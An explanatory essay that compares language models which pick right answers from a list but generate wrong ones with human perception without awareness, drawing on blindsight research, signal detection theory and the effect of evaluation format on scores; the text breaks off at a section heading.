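# Gaps between choosing and generating answers in language models, compared with perception without awareness

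## Measures of awareness and how a language model answers

Perception without awareness is the ability to respond correctly to a stimulus that one reports not perceiving. Psychologists have studied it since the late nineteenth century, mostly by comparing what people can tell apart with what they say they saw. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show a similar pattern when they write a wrong answer to a question but pick the right answer from a list. How far the similarity extends depends a good deal on how researchers measure each ability.

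One of the best-known human cases is a man known as DB. In 1973 surgeons removed a malformation of blood vessels from the back of his brain, along with part of the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex that receives signals from the eyes. He lost sight in the left half of his visual field. More than thirty years later, in *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?* (Carey, Trevethan and colleagues, 2012), DB looked at a central cross while a tone sounded and a small striped patch appeared in his blind field for a tenth of a second. The patch could be in any of four positions, spaced 7 degrees of visual angle apart in a row, and it had the same average brightness as the screen so that he could not locate it by stray light. DB then touched the screen where he thought the patch had been. He rated his awareness on every trial and never reported any. His finger landed 2.74 degrees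 from the target on average, against 2.47 degrees for five sighted men of his age. Five controls are too few to rule out a modest deficit, but someone who always pointed at the middle of the row would have missed by 7 degrees on average. Neuropsychologists call this residual vision blindsight.

The language model case concerns words for relatives. Hindi has separate terms for a father's mother (*dadi*) and a mother's mother (*nani*), while English uses "grandmother" for both. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) prompted GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to write short birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts stated the exact relationship. For a maternal grandmother, the model wrote *dadiji*, the respectful form of the word for a paternal grandmother. Over 75 combinations of relation, language and speaker,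 with six attempts at each, it produced an accepted term 36% of the time. When it was then shown four terms in the native script for each combination and asked for the letter of the right one, it picked correctly in 68 of the 75.

At least 246 of the 288 failures in the written messages concern a relative whose term the model picked correctly from the list. A 36% success rate over 450 attempts leaves 288 failures, and the seven combinations on which the model chose wrongly can account for at most 42 of them. Some of the 246 may not be real failures, since Pardasani and Singh scored the messages by searching for listed spellings, and the search could miss a valid regional form. But it would take a great many such forms to close a gap of 55 points.

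### Two thresholds

Consciousness researchers sort tests like DB's by what the person has to do. The usual division comes from *Priming with and without awareness* (Cheesman and Merikle, 1984), which distinguished two thresholds. The objective threshold is the stimulus strength below which a person's forced choices about the stimulus fall to chance. In a forced choice, the person must pick one of a few supplied candidates, even if the pick feels like a pure guess. To find the threshold, the experimenter makes the stimulus briefer or fainter until the picks are no better than chance. The experimenter knows what was on the screen, so each pick can be marked right or wrong.

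The subjective threshold is the stimulus strength below which a person reports no awareness of the stimulus, or claims to be guessing. It relies on the person's description of their own state, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect. When the subjective threshold lies above the objective one, people can choose correctly at strengths between the two while denying that they saw anything. The patches shown to DB fell in that range for him.

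The width of the range depends partly on how readily a person says "I saw it". When two people see the same faint glimmer, one may report it and the other may say "nothing". Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients are cautious reporters like the second person, a claim that most of the field rejects. Understanding that dispute, or its counterpart in language models, requires separating how much information a system has from how readily it answers yes.

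### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer detects a target from how readily the observer says yes. It assumes that each trial yields an amount of evidence, a single number that varies from trial to trial. Trials with a target yield more evidence on average than blank trials, but the two distributions overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those means. When c is positive, the observer is conservative and requires more evidence to say yes than an unbiased observer would.

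An experimenter cannot observe the evidence directly, only two rates. The hit rate H is the share of target trials on which the observer says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of blank trials on which the observer says yes. If both sets of evidence follow normal curves with equal spread, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The formulas follow in a few steps. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the blank trials centre on −d′/2 and the target trials on +d′/2. The share of target trials above the cutoff is then the normal area up to d′/2 − c, which makes z(H) equal to d′/2 − c. By the same reasoning z(F) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the two gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

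An observer with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Another observer says yes to only 31% of targets and 0.6% of blanks. If half the trials are blank, this observer answers 65% of them correctly, compared with 84% for the first, yet d′ is again 2. Only the cutoff, c, differs, at 1.5. For someone who answers no on every trial, the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. Since z(0) is minus infinity, neither formula gives a finite value, and the denials cannot show whether the evidence was missing or the cutoff was too high for it to meet.

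Forced choice avoids this problem. Suppose a target appears in one of two time intervals and the observer must say which. Phillips explains that people choose the interval with the stronger sensory response, so their choice doesn't depend on a cutoff. An observer with a d′ of 2 will choose correctly about 92% of the time, even if they would have said each interval was empty when asked about it separately.

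The AUC (area under the curve) applies the same idea to any graded score. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Under the assumptions above, the AUC equals the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2, which is again 0.92 when d′ is 2. Calculating the AUC does not require a cutoff or normally distributed scores.

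Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the same formulas to study when a language model decides to act, for instance by calling a piece of software. A hit is a case where the model acts when it should, and a false alarm is a case where it acts when it should not. They warn that values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable, because its zero point depends on the mix of examples in the test. They also warn that c reflects every bias in the response, so a model that merely favours the word No will look like one that requires a lot of evidence.

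### How a language model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen3-8B, the Alibaba model at the centre of Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, runs to 151,936 tokens. The network has many layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long, for every token of the text so far. Such a vector is a hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at the final token, the network computes one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A standard formula then turns the logits ℓ into next-token probabilities:

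p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

At this point the model has produced 151,936 probabilities, and decoding is the rule that turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a temperature. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. The chosen token is added to the text and the whole computation runs again for the next one, so an early error affects everything after it.

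The decoding rule can change a model's answer even when nothing inside the network differs. Suppose that, where a greeting should name the relative, a model gives a probability of 0.45 to the token that begins *dadiji* and 0.30 to the token that begins *naniji*, the correct word. Greedy decoding will write *dadiji* every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 will write *naniji* in about three greetings out of ten. In the kinship case, Pardasani and Singh sampled the greetings at a temperature of 0.7 but collected the letter choices at a temperature of 0, so their two tests differ in decoding as well as in format.

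A readout is any procedure that turns a system's internal state into a measurable answer, and a researcher can choose among several for the same question. In free generation, the model writes an answer without being shown any candidates. Forced choice has two common versions for models. The researcher can list the options and have the model write the letter of one, as Pardasani and Singh did, or can calculate the probability the model assigns to each candidate and take the highest, as Wen and colleagues do. The model writes nothing in the second version. In verification, the researcher gives the model one candidate answer and asks whether it is correct.

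Verification also yields a graded score, the logit margin, which is the output score for YES minus the output score for NO. A positive margin means that YES is more likely than NO, so greedy decoding in effect puts a cutoff at zero. If a model's margins run from −3 to −1 for correct candidates and from −6 to −4 for wrong ones, it will answer NO to everything. Its accuracy on a balanced test will be 50%, the same as that of a model with no information, but its AUC will be 1 because every correct candidate scores higher than every wrong one.

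Researchers can also bypass the output by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states. They run the model over many examples with known labels, save the hidden states at one layer, train the probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. For example, in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) train probes to predict which of ten cultures a mythological figure belongs to. They compare the probes with a classifier given only the spelling of the name, since a probe might otherwise succeed by picking up on spelling alone. Even a probe that passes such a check shows only that the property can be recovered from the hidden states, not that the model uses it. The probe is also trained on labels that the model never received.

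### Two readings of the gaps

The kinship case is an example of a discrimination-generation gap, a difference between how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones and how well it generates right ones. The gap can also be in the opposite direction, when a model writes a correct answer and then rejects it.

In what can be called the parallel reading, such gaps share the structure of discrimination without awareness. The system has information that some of its responses use, but the response we would naturally treat as its report does not use it. This reading concerns how information and responses connect, and does not require that a model be conscious of anything. Chelombitko and colleagues come close to it when they place the failure to name a mythological figure "at readout, not at representation". *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) goes further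 and applies the methods of perceptual psychology directly to hidden states. It argues that structure at the boundary of a category is evidence for the category whether or not the system can report it.

On the readout interpretation, the gaps show only that different tests of one system give different results. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) compares them to a more ordinary human case, a patient who can match a word to a picture but cannot name the picture. Choosing among candidates requires a model only to rank a few answers, while writing an answer requires producing it exactly. A patient who can point to a comb but cannot say "comb" is not perceiving the comb unconsciously. Pardasani and Singh interpret their result similarly. Their list displayed the terms, so the model did not have to produce the spelling or the script. They therefore call the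 difference an evaluation-format gap and do not treat it as proof that the vocabulary is intact. A model can also pick the right answer from a short list by luck, which rarely happens in free generation.

Two differences between the opening cases seem to me to favour the readout reading at the outset.

DB pointed and gave his rating on the same trial, after the same flash. GPT-OSS-120B gave its wrong word and its right letter in response to separate prompts, one of which contained the answer. A probe partly removes this difference, because it can use the hidden states from the same run that produced the wrong word. A second difference is harder to remove: DB's denial was a report about himself, whereas *dadiji* is a mistake about Hindi. A closer counterpart to DB would be a model that answers "I don't know" and then chooses well above chance.

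Neither difference settles the question. If a gap disappears once both tests have the same input, the same candidates and a score that needs no cutoff, the readout explanation fully accounts for it. If the gap remains under those conditions, the parallel is still possible, but its defenders would have to find something in the model that corresponds to DB's denial of seeing.

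## How human studies test for perception without awareness

To demonstrate perception without awareness, an experimenter has to show that a person took in information about a stimulus without being aware of it. Counting correct answers is enough to show that the person took in the information. Awareness is harder to rule out, because people may, for various reasons, deny seeing something they saw.

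Many early claims failed on this point. In the 1890s the psychologist Boris Sidis and others showed people very dim or distant stimuli and asked them to guess between options. Phillips recounts that participants in such experiments complained that they could not see the stimuli, then guessed well above chance. Sidis concluded that we each contain a "secondary subwaking self" that perceives what the waking self cannot. In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen argued for a simpler explanation, that the participants had seen the stimuli faintly. A faint impression is enough to beat chance on a forced choice, though the person may not call it seeing. Daniel Holender took a similar view in a 1986 review of experiments on words that people said they had not identified. He wrote that signal detection analysis removes "much of the mystery" from the results.

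### What caution alone can do

An observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a very cautious criterion c of 2 illustrates Eriksen's point. The formulas for hits and false alarms give z(H) = 0.75 − 2 = −1.25 and z(F) = −0.75 − 2 = −2.75, so the observer says "seen" on about 11% of target trials and 0.3% of blank trials. Anyone who took those answers at face value would conclude that the observer does not see nearly nine targets in ten.

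Now put the target in one of two intervals and ask which one. The evidence from the target interval is higher by 1.5 on average, and the difference between two independent samples has a standard deviation of √2. The observer picks the interval with more evidence, so the chance of being right is

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.5/1.41) ≈ 0.86

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z. The observer misses 89% of the targets in one task and gets 86% of the choices right in the other, using the same evidence in both. Conservative reporting alone produces the dissociation, just as a badly placed cutoff can make a language model reject answers that it ranks correctly.

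Discarding the trials on which people report awareness, a common precaution, barely helps. This observer is still right on about 84% of the trials in which the evidence in both intervals stays below the cutoff.

None of this proves that the observer was aware of the targets they denied seeing. Signal detection theory describes evidence and responses, but not how much evidence a person needs to have an experience. The argument about blindsight is largely about that amount.

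### The dispute over patient GY

GY is the most studied blindsight patient. When he was eight, bleeding after a traffic accident destroyed almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, and he lost sight on his right side. He recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet in some tests of his blind field, he could report the direction of a moving stimulus almost without error.

In 1997 Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, asked whether caution could explain this. They gave GY a yes/no task and a forced-choice task with the same stimulus and measured his sensitivity (d′) in each, independently of his criterion. Forced choice has two intervals, which supply two samples of evidence, so in theory its d′ should be √2 times the yes/no d′. Sighted controls fitted that rule. GY's forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes/no answers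 predicted, and a high criterion alone cannot explain that, because it does not change d′. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same pattern in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The difference did not appear for near-threshold stimuli shown on the healthy side.

Azzopardi and Cowey published a second round of tests on GY in 1998, and the results helped the sceptics more. His criterion was about 2 when he answered yes or no and about 0 in forced choice, so he was as cautious as the observer in the worked example. For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, and caution could explain his denials. He showed the extra gap only for static targets.

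Phillips argues that GY's vision for static targets is conscious too, but badly degraded and unlike ordinary sight. He explains the extra gap with a suggestion Azzopardi and Cowey made in 2001, that GY's cutoff varied from trial to trial. The formula for d′ assumes a fixed cutoff, so any variation acts like extra noise. If an observer's true d′ is 1.5 and the cutoff varies with a standard deviation of 1, the yes/no answers will give a d′ of only 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. Forced choice has no cutoff, so its estimate stays correct. GY's responses depended on his earlier ones, which fits this account.

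Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that GY's cutoff may have been unstable, but ask why this would happen only with static targets. GY was sometimes aware of motion. In their view, he had no experience of the static targets to guide where he set his cutoff, so he had to keep working it out. The instability would then result from his lack of awareness. They acknowledge that Phillips could instead argue that GY uses motion in his blind field in everyday life, and so has more past experience to steady his judgements, but they know of no evidence that blindsight patients do this.

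They put more weight on experiments that match performance between the two halves of the visual field. Persaud and colleagues (2011) weakened the stimuli on GY's healthy side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the healthy side and 3% in the blind field. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, which counts against a general reluctance to commit himself there. But his high bets followed his accuracy from trial to trial less closely than on the healthy side. He seems to have known he was doing well without being able to tell which answers were correct.

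Phillips replies to the matching argument by saying that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light is red from the position of the lit lamp, and will score as well as anyone else. Phillips also cites experiments in which sighted people identify a shape followed by a mask. Lau and Passingham (2006) found that people did equally well when the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds after the shape, but reported seeing the shape less often at 33. Jannati and Di Lollo later pointed out that the shape and mask fuse into a single object at the shorter delay. People can work out the shape from the blend and still be reluctant to say they saw it. GY might be relying on similarly odd cues in his blind field.

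Part of the disagreement is about whether a criterion affects perception or only the report. Michel and Lau propose two criteria. A response criterion is the cutoff for saying yes, and payments or instructions can move it. A perceptual criterion is the level of sensory activity below which a person has no experience at all. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, but people do not then hallucinate faint elephants. On this account, the perceptual criterion in blindsight is so high that activity strong enough to guide a choice still falls below it. Michel and Lau cite evidence that some criterion shifts are perceptual, including an experiment that directly altered activity in the visual cortex of mice. The mice became more or less ready to respond, with little change in sensitivity, and the changes were too unpredictable for them to have adjusted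 their strategy.

A shift in either criterion changes hit and false-alarm rates in the same way, so GY's c of 2 fits both accounts. Michel and Lau point out that if sceptics attribute all criterion effects to the report, awareness can never differ between two conditions with equal sensitivity, and no experiment can count in favour of blindsight. A d′ above zero doesn't show that the sceptics are right either. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* includes the objection that machines can discriminate stimuli without any apparent consciousness.

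Researchers have tried to avoid relying on yes/no reports. Persaud and Cowey (2008) asked GY to name the place where a striped patch had *not* appeared, which should be easy for someone who consciously sees the patch. In his blind field, at high contrast, GY picked the patch's actual location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when he was asked to pick it (64%). Persaud and Cowey took this as proof that the information was unconscious. Phillips shows how caution could produce the same errors. If GY chose the place with the stronger signal by default, and switched to the other place only when he was sure he had seen something, he would hardly ever switch.

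Other researchers have replaced yes-or-no reports with a graded scale. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, replicated the usual blindsight results in a patient known as GR, but a third experiment led them to doubt that her discrimination was unconscious. Phillips (2019) re-examined raw data on two other patients and traced their apparent unawareness to very conservative criteria for reporting awareness. Researchers disagree about a patient called SL. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* reports that she rated her experience as nil on 70% to 99% of blank trials, depending on the task, so her ratings tracked whether something was there. But Michel and Lau object that she performed at chance on four of five tasks while reporting some awareness on more than half the trials. A vague sense that something happened cannot explain how a patient tells one orientation from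 another. They add that DB's performance sometimes improved when experimenters arranged conditions so that he acknowledged no experience at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that faint experiences explained his performance.

### Blank trials and inattentional blindness

Findings from single patients are open to dispute, and there is much more data on ordinary observers. In inattentional blindness, people busy with a demanding task fail to report something obvious. About half the people who count basketball passes in a well-known video do not report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Researchers normally ask viewers afterwards only whether they noticed anything unusual, and treat every "no" as blindness. Because every viewer is shown the unexpected object, researchers cannot count false alarms and so cannot calculate a criterion.

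Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. Some of the experiments included participants who were shown nothing unexpected. In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to the left or right for a fifth of a second. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of this group chose correctly. The line is unexpected only the first time, so each participant could be tested only once, and Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers as though they came from one "super subject".

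The last experiment had the most participants and allows the criterion to be worked out. For five seconds an orange or green shape crossed the screen while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. A quarter of the participants saw only the squares. When the shape was there, 71% said that they had noticed something; when it was not, 7.2% did. A standard correction, which adds half a response to each count so that none can be zero, leaves the hit rate at 0.71 and makes the false-alarm rate 0.073. That gives

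d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.073) = 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0

c = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

so participants as a group leaned towards saying no, though far less than GY did. The 2,339 people who missed the shape could still say something about it afterwards. Their d′ was 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle and 0.12 for its colour, which correspond to about 55% and 52% correct for someone with no preference between the options. They did no better than chance on which side it had been.

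These effects are small, and the same pooled score could arise because everyone had a little information or because a few people saw the shape clearly and said no. Nartker and colleagues partly addressed this in another experiment by asking people how confident they were in their yes or no answers. The 204 people who said no with the highest confidence still located the line above chance, with a d′ of 0.34, or about 60% correct. Across everyone in that experiment, this confidence predicted accuracy on the side question, as expected if awareness comes in degrees. Earlier experiments were too small for this kind of analysis, and a 2022 meta-analysis by de P Nobre and colleagues concluded that the apparent effects in those experiments vanished after a correction for publication bias.

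Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may be partly aware of objects they deny noticing. The absent trials show that "no" often means "not sure enough to say yes", but they don't show that the information people still had about the objects was conscious. A defender of unconscious perception could cite the same 63.6% as support.

### Comparing visibility without a cutoff

One way to avoid the criterion problem is to make the question about awareness a forced choice as well. Peters and Lau (2015) had people judge the orientation of a striped patch in two intervals, one of which was secretly empty, and then bet on the judgement in which they felt more confident. If people could judge the patch's orientation better than chance but bet on the empty interval as often as the full one, they would have perceived the patch unconsciously. Peters and Lau found no sign of this. But their test sets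 a high bar for unconscious perception, since a person might notice that *something* was there without being aware of its orientation, and would then bet correctly and count as aware. Michel argues more broadly in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that many procedures classify too little perception as unconscious.

Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, therefore put a stimulus in both intervals. A Vernier stimulus is two short vertical lines, one above the other. In one interval, one line was slightly offset to the left or right of the other, and in the other interval they lined up exactly. Participants judged the direction of the offset in each interval, without knowing that one had none, and then said in which interval the offset was more visible. To make the task hard, the experimenters either followed the lines with a mask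 or showed them for one to three milliseconds. Twelve people did about 1,900 trials each, and after exclusions nine remained in the masked condition and eleven in the unmasked one.

At the shortest unmasked duration, 0.98 milliseconds, participants got the direction right 55.1% of the time but picked the interval with the offset as the more visible one only 46.8% of the time. Amerio and colleagues evaluated both figures with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data favoured above-chance discrimination by about seven to one and chance-level visibility by nearly four to one. Visibility results were similar at 1.15 milliseconds. With the mask, discrimination at the shortest delay was 58.0% and visibility was 50.8%, but the Bayes factor for visibility was too close to 1 to support either hypothesis.

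To count this as discrimination of something invisible, Amerio and colleagues also required that the visibility choice carry no information about whether the discrimination was correct, but it did carry some. At 1.15 milliseconds participants picked the offset interval 51.5% of the time when they had the direction right and 42.7% of the time when they had it wrong. At 0.98 milliseconds the difference was only two percentage points, but the Bayes factor still favoured a real difference by 21 to one. Participants were also biased towards the first interval. At 0.98 milliseconds they found the offset 57.6% of the time when it came first and 36.0% when it came second, so they chose the first interval on about 61% of trials. A forced choice removes the cutoff for saying "seen", but people can still favour one interval when they have no other basis for choosing.

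Amerio and colleagues also fitted seven mathematical models of an observer, each with and without extra noise in the visibility judgement. The versions with extra noise predicted new data slightly better, and the noise was larger in the harder conditions, as expected if participants had imperfect access to the evidence behind their choices. The researchers describe the behaviour as mildly blindsight-like and do not claim conclusive evidence of unconscious perception.

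### Confidence as a test

Checking whether visibility judgements follow accuracy is one of several tests based on confidence. Psychologists who study implicit learning use two simple ones. Under the guessing criterion, they check whether accuracy is above chance on the trials where people say they are guessing. If it is, people have knowledge that they don't know they have. Under the zero-correlation criterion, they check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If not, people cannot tell their knowledge from guesswork.

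Eriksen's objection also applies to the guessing criterion, because "guess" needs a cutoff too. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 1.5 is choosing between left and right, and says "guess" whenever the evidence is within half a standard deviation of the midpoint. About 30% of trials will count as guesses, and the observer will be right on 59% of them, which is well above chance, even though the observer's confidence perfectly tracks the strength of the evidence.

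Testing the zero-correlation criterion takes a lot of data. When sensitivity is low, even an ideal observer's confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly. With a d′ of 0.3, such an observer is right on 56% of trials overall, 59% of the more confident half and 52% of the rest. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take well over a thousand trials, and researchers running a smaller study could easily mistake it for zero.

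Meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, expresses how well confidence tracks accuracy in the same units as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person used all the evidence behind the choices when rating confidence. If d′ is 1.5 and meta-d′ is near zero, the evidence guided the choices but not the confidence ratings. Meta-d′ also separates how well confidence tracks accuracy from how readily the person reports high confidence, much as d′ separates sensitivity from criterion.

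It is still a measure of confidence, and a person might have a clear experience but misjudge whether it led to the right answer. *Deflating inflation* makes this objection to Ko and Lau's model of blindsight, which uses criterion responses and confidence ratings as indicators of what patients experience. The paper argues that Ko and Lau assume this connection without arguing for it.

Confidence can also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones in people who perform at chance. In *Blind Insight*, Scott and colleagues (2014) had 450 people judge whether each of a series of items obeyed a set of rules, a task called artificial grammar learning, and rate their confidence each time. They used some of each person's answers to find the people who performed at chance, then looked at the same people's remaining answers, since anyone who had scored at chance by bad luck would do better on a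 fresh set. On the remaining answers, this group was still no better than chance, but its members were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

This is the reverse of blindsight, and it is hard to explain with a model in which choice and confidence draw on one stream of evidence, because evidence that cannot support the choice should not support the confidence either. One way it can happen is that high and low accuracy average out to chance. Someone who is right on 80% of a quarter of the items and feels sure of them, but is right on only 40% of the rest and feels unsure, scores exactly 50% overall. Scoring at chance therefore does not always mean having no information.

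### Requirements for a valid dissociation

A convincing case of perception without awareness would have to meet the following conditions. None of the experiments above meets all of them.

- Both tests use the same stimuli, preferably on the same trials.
- The awareness question concerns the feature that the person discriminates. Noticing that something appeared is not awareness of its orientation.
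- Experimenters measure discrimination and awareness without a cutoff, or include blank trials so that they can separate sensitivity from criterion. They also check that the criterion is stable.
- There is enough data to support the claim that awareness is absent. A failure to find awareness in a small sample is not evidence that there was none.
- Confidence or visibility judgements don't distinguish correct responses from errors.
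- If experimenters select unaware people or trials, they test them on data that they didn't use for the selection.

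## Why the test format changes the score

A person who guesses left or right on a blank trial will be correct half the time, and human studies of awareness use that rate to judge when someone has no information about a stimulus. Tests of language models differ in what information they give the model and in how often a guess succeeds, so the same model can do poorly on one test and well on another.

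### Seven readouts

Researchers use two versions of free generation and two of forced choice, and they have three ways to score a single candidate.

| Readout | Input | Computation | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy generation | The question | The most probable token at each step | Near zero, with no fixed value |
| Repeated sampling | The question | Many answers drawn at random | Near zero for one draw, higher if any correct draw counts |
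| Whole-answer probability | The question and one candidate | The product of the candidate's token probabilities | None for one score; 0.5 for ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
| Length-normalised probability | The question and one candidate | The same product, averaged per token | As above |
| Verification by "True" | The question, one candidate and a request to judge it | The probability of the token "True" | 0.5 for ranking; 50% for yes/no answers on a balanced test |
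| Option letter | The question and m labelled options | The most probable label | 1/m |
| Option likelihood | The question and m options, usually scored one at a time | The option with the highest whole-answer probability | 1/m |

The probability of a whole answer *a* with *n* tokens, given a question *q*, is

P(a|q) = p(a₁|q) × p(a₂|q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ|q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

A researcher can calculate this for any answer, even one the model would never write, by feeding in the answer's tokens and recording the probability the model gave each one.

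Greedy decoding can miss the answer with the highest P(a|q). Suppose a model gives one opening token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Five equally likely answers start with the first token, and only one starts with the second. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces an answer with a probability of 0.12, although the answer that starts with the second token has a probability of 0.4.

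Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much such choices matter. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 hard questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Greedy generation was right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking a sampled answer at random gave 13.3%, taking the most common one 22.0%, and taking the one with the highest P(a|q) 22.3%. Counting a question as solved if any sampled answer was right gave 44.3%.

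Computing that last number requires the answer key, and luck can inflate it. Someone who makes 1,000 random guesses from a pool of 1,000 equally plausible names has a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Gekhman and colleagues also suggest that some of these successes are guesses.

### Scoring a candidate that the researcher supplies

Every extra token multiplies P(a|q) by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the nth root of P(a|q), where n is the number of tokens in the answer. It can also rank a wrong answer above a right one, as happened when Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, which company produced the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

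The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "BMW Group" 0.001. Normalising for length reversed the order of the last two, giving 0.110 for "Volvo" and 0.114 for "BMW Group". These figures are consistent with taking the square root for "Volvo", at two tokens, and the cube root for "BMW Group", at three. Verification changed the order again. The probability of "True" was 0.980 for both "BMW Group" and the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", compared with 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo".

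Gekhman and colleagues score a readout by the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher, which is the AUC for a single question. Two right and four wrong candidates gave eight pairs. Ranking by whole-answer probability put three pairs in the correct order, length-normalised probability two, and verification five. A random ordering would get four right on average, so the same model scored below chance on the first two readouts and above chance on verification.

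When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, it must connect the right content to the right label, and a model that favours the first label will do badly for a reason unrelated to the question. Scoring each option by its likelihood avoids labels, but it gives higher scores to common or short wording, which has a high probability after almost any question.

### What chance means without options

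With four options, a score of 25% suggests that the model's choices carry no information about the answer. Free generation has no comparable baseline because the number of possible answers depends on the question, from seven for a continent to about eight billion for someone's spouse. A model could also beat a uniform guess by naming the most common answer of the right type.

A model that scores zero in free generation may still have information about the answer. In human studies, d′ is zero at the objective threshold, but greedy generation can fail on every trial even when d′ is well above zero.

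Suppose each possible answer is one token, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20, one wrong answer 0.35 and another 0.25. Twenty other wrong answers get 0.01 each.

Greedy decoding always fails because it writes the most likely answer, which has a probability of 0.35 and is wrong. Sampling gives the right answer one time in five. Ten samples will include the right answer at least once 89% of the time, but a majority vote over many samples will give the same wrong answer as greedy decoding.

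The score on a four-option likelihood test depends entirely on the other three options. If neither strong rival is on the list, the right answer has the highest probability and the model always succeeds. If either is there, it always fails. A test-writer who draws three wrong options at random from the 22 will leave out both rivals with a probability of

(20 × 19 × 18) / (22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.74

If the test-writer lists the most common mistakes as the wrong options, the model will score zero. The model's distribution is the same whichever options are listed, and the right answer always ranks third in it. The 74% can therefore be explained without a hidden store of information that generation cannot reach.

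In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of questions, using both selection and free generation, and let the models revise their answers. Selection was more accurate on questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, but free generation was more accurate on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The choice of options may explain this result, since a list of options for the misconception questions can show the model the strongest competing answers.

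### Set size with fixed sensitivity

Signal detection theory extends the two-interval forced choice to any number of options. The evidence for each option comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is d′ for the right option and 0 for each wrong one. The observer again picks the option with the most evidence.

Suppose the right option produces evidence x. One wrong option falls below x with probability Φ(x), and all m − 1 of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(m−1), provided they are independent. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the chance of a correct choice:

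P(m) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve. With two options the integral reduces to Φ(d′/√2), the forced-choice formula for two intervals. When d′ is 0 it equals 1/m, which is chance. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, tabulated the d′ that corresponds to each accuracy. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, showed that a single normal curve approximates the integral to within a quarter of a percentage point:

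P(m) ≈ Φ((d′ − μ)/σ)

Here μ and σ describe the strongest wrong option and depend only on m. For four options, μ is 0.839 and σ is 1.255, so a d′ of 2 gives Φ(0.926), or 0.82. For 1,000 options, μ is 3.239 and σ is 1.059, which gives Φ(−1.17), or 0.12. The same observer is correct 92% of the time with two options, 82% with four, 32% with 100 and 12% with 1,000. A researcher who saw only the 92% and 12% figures might conclude that they measured two separate abilities.

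### How well the formula fits language models

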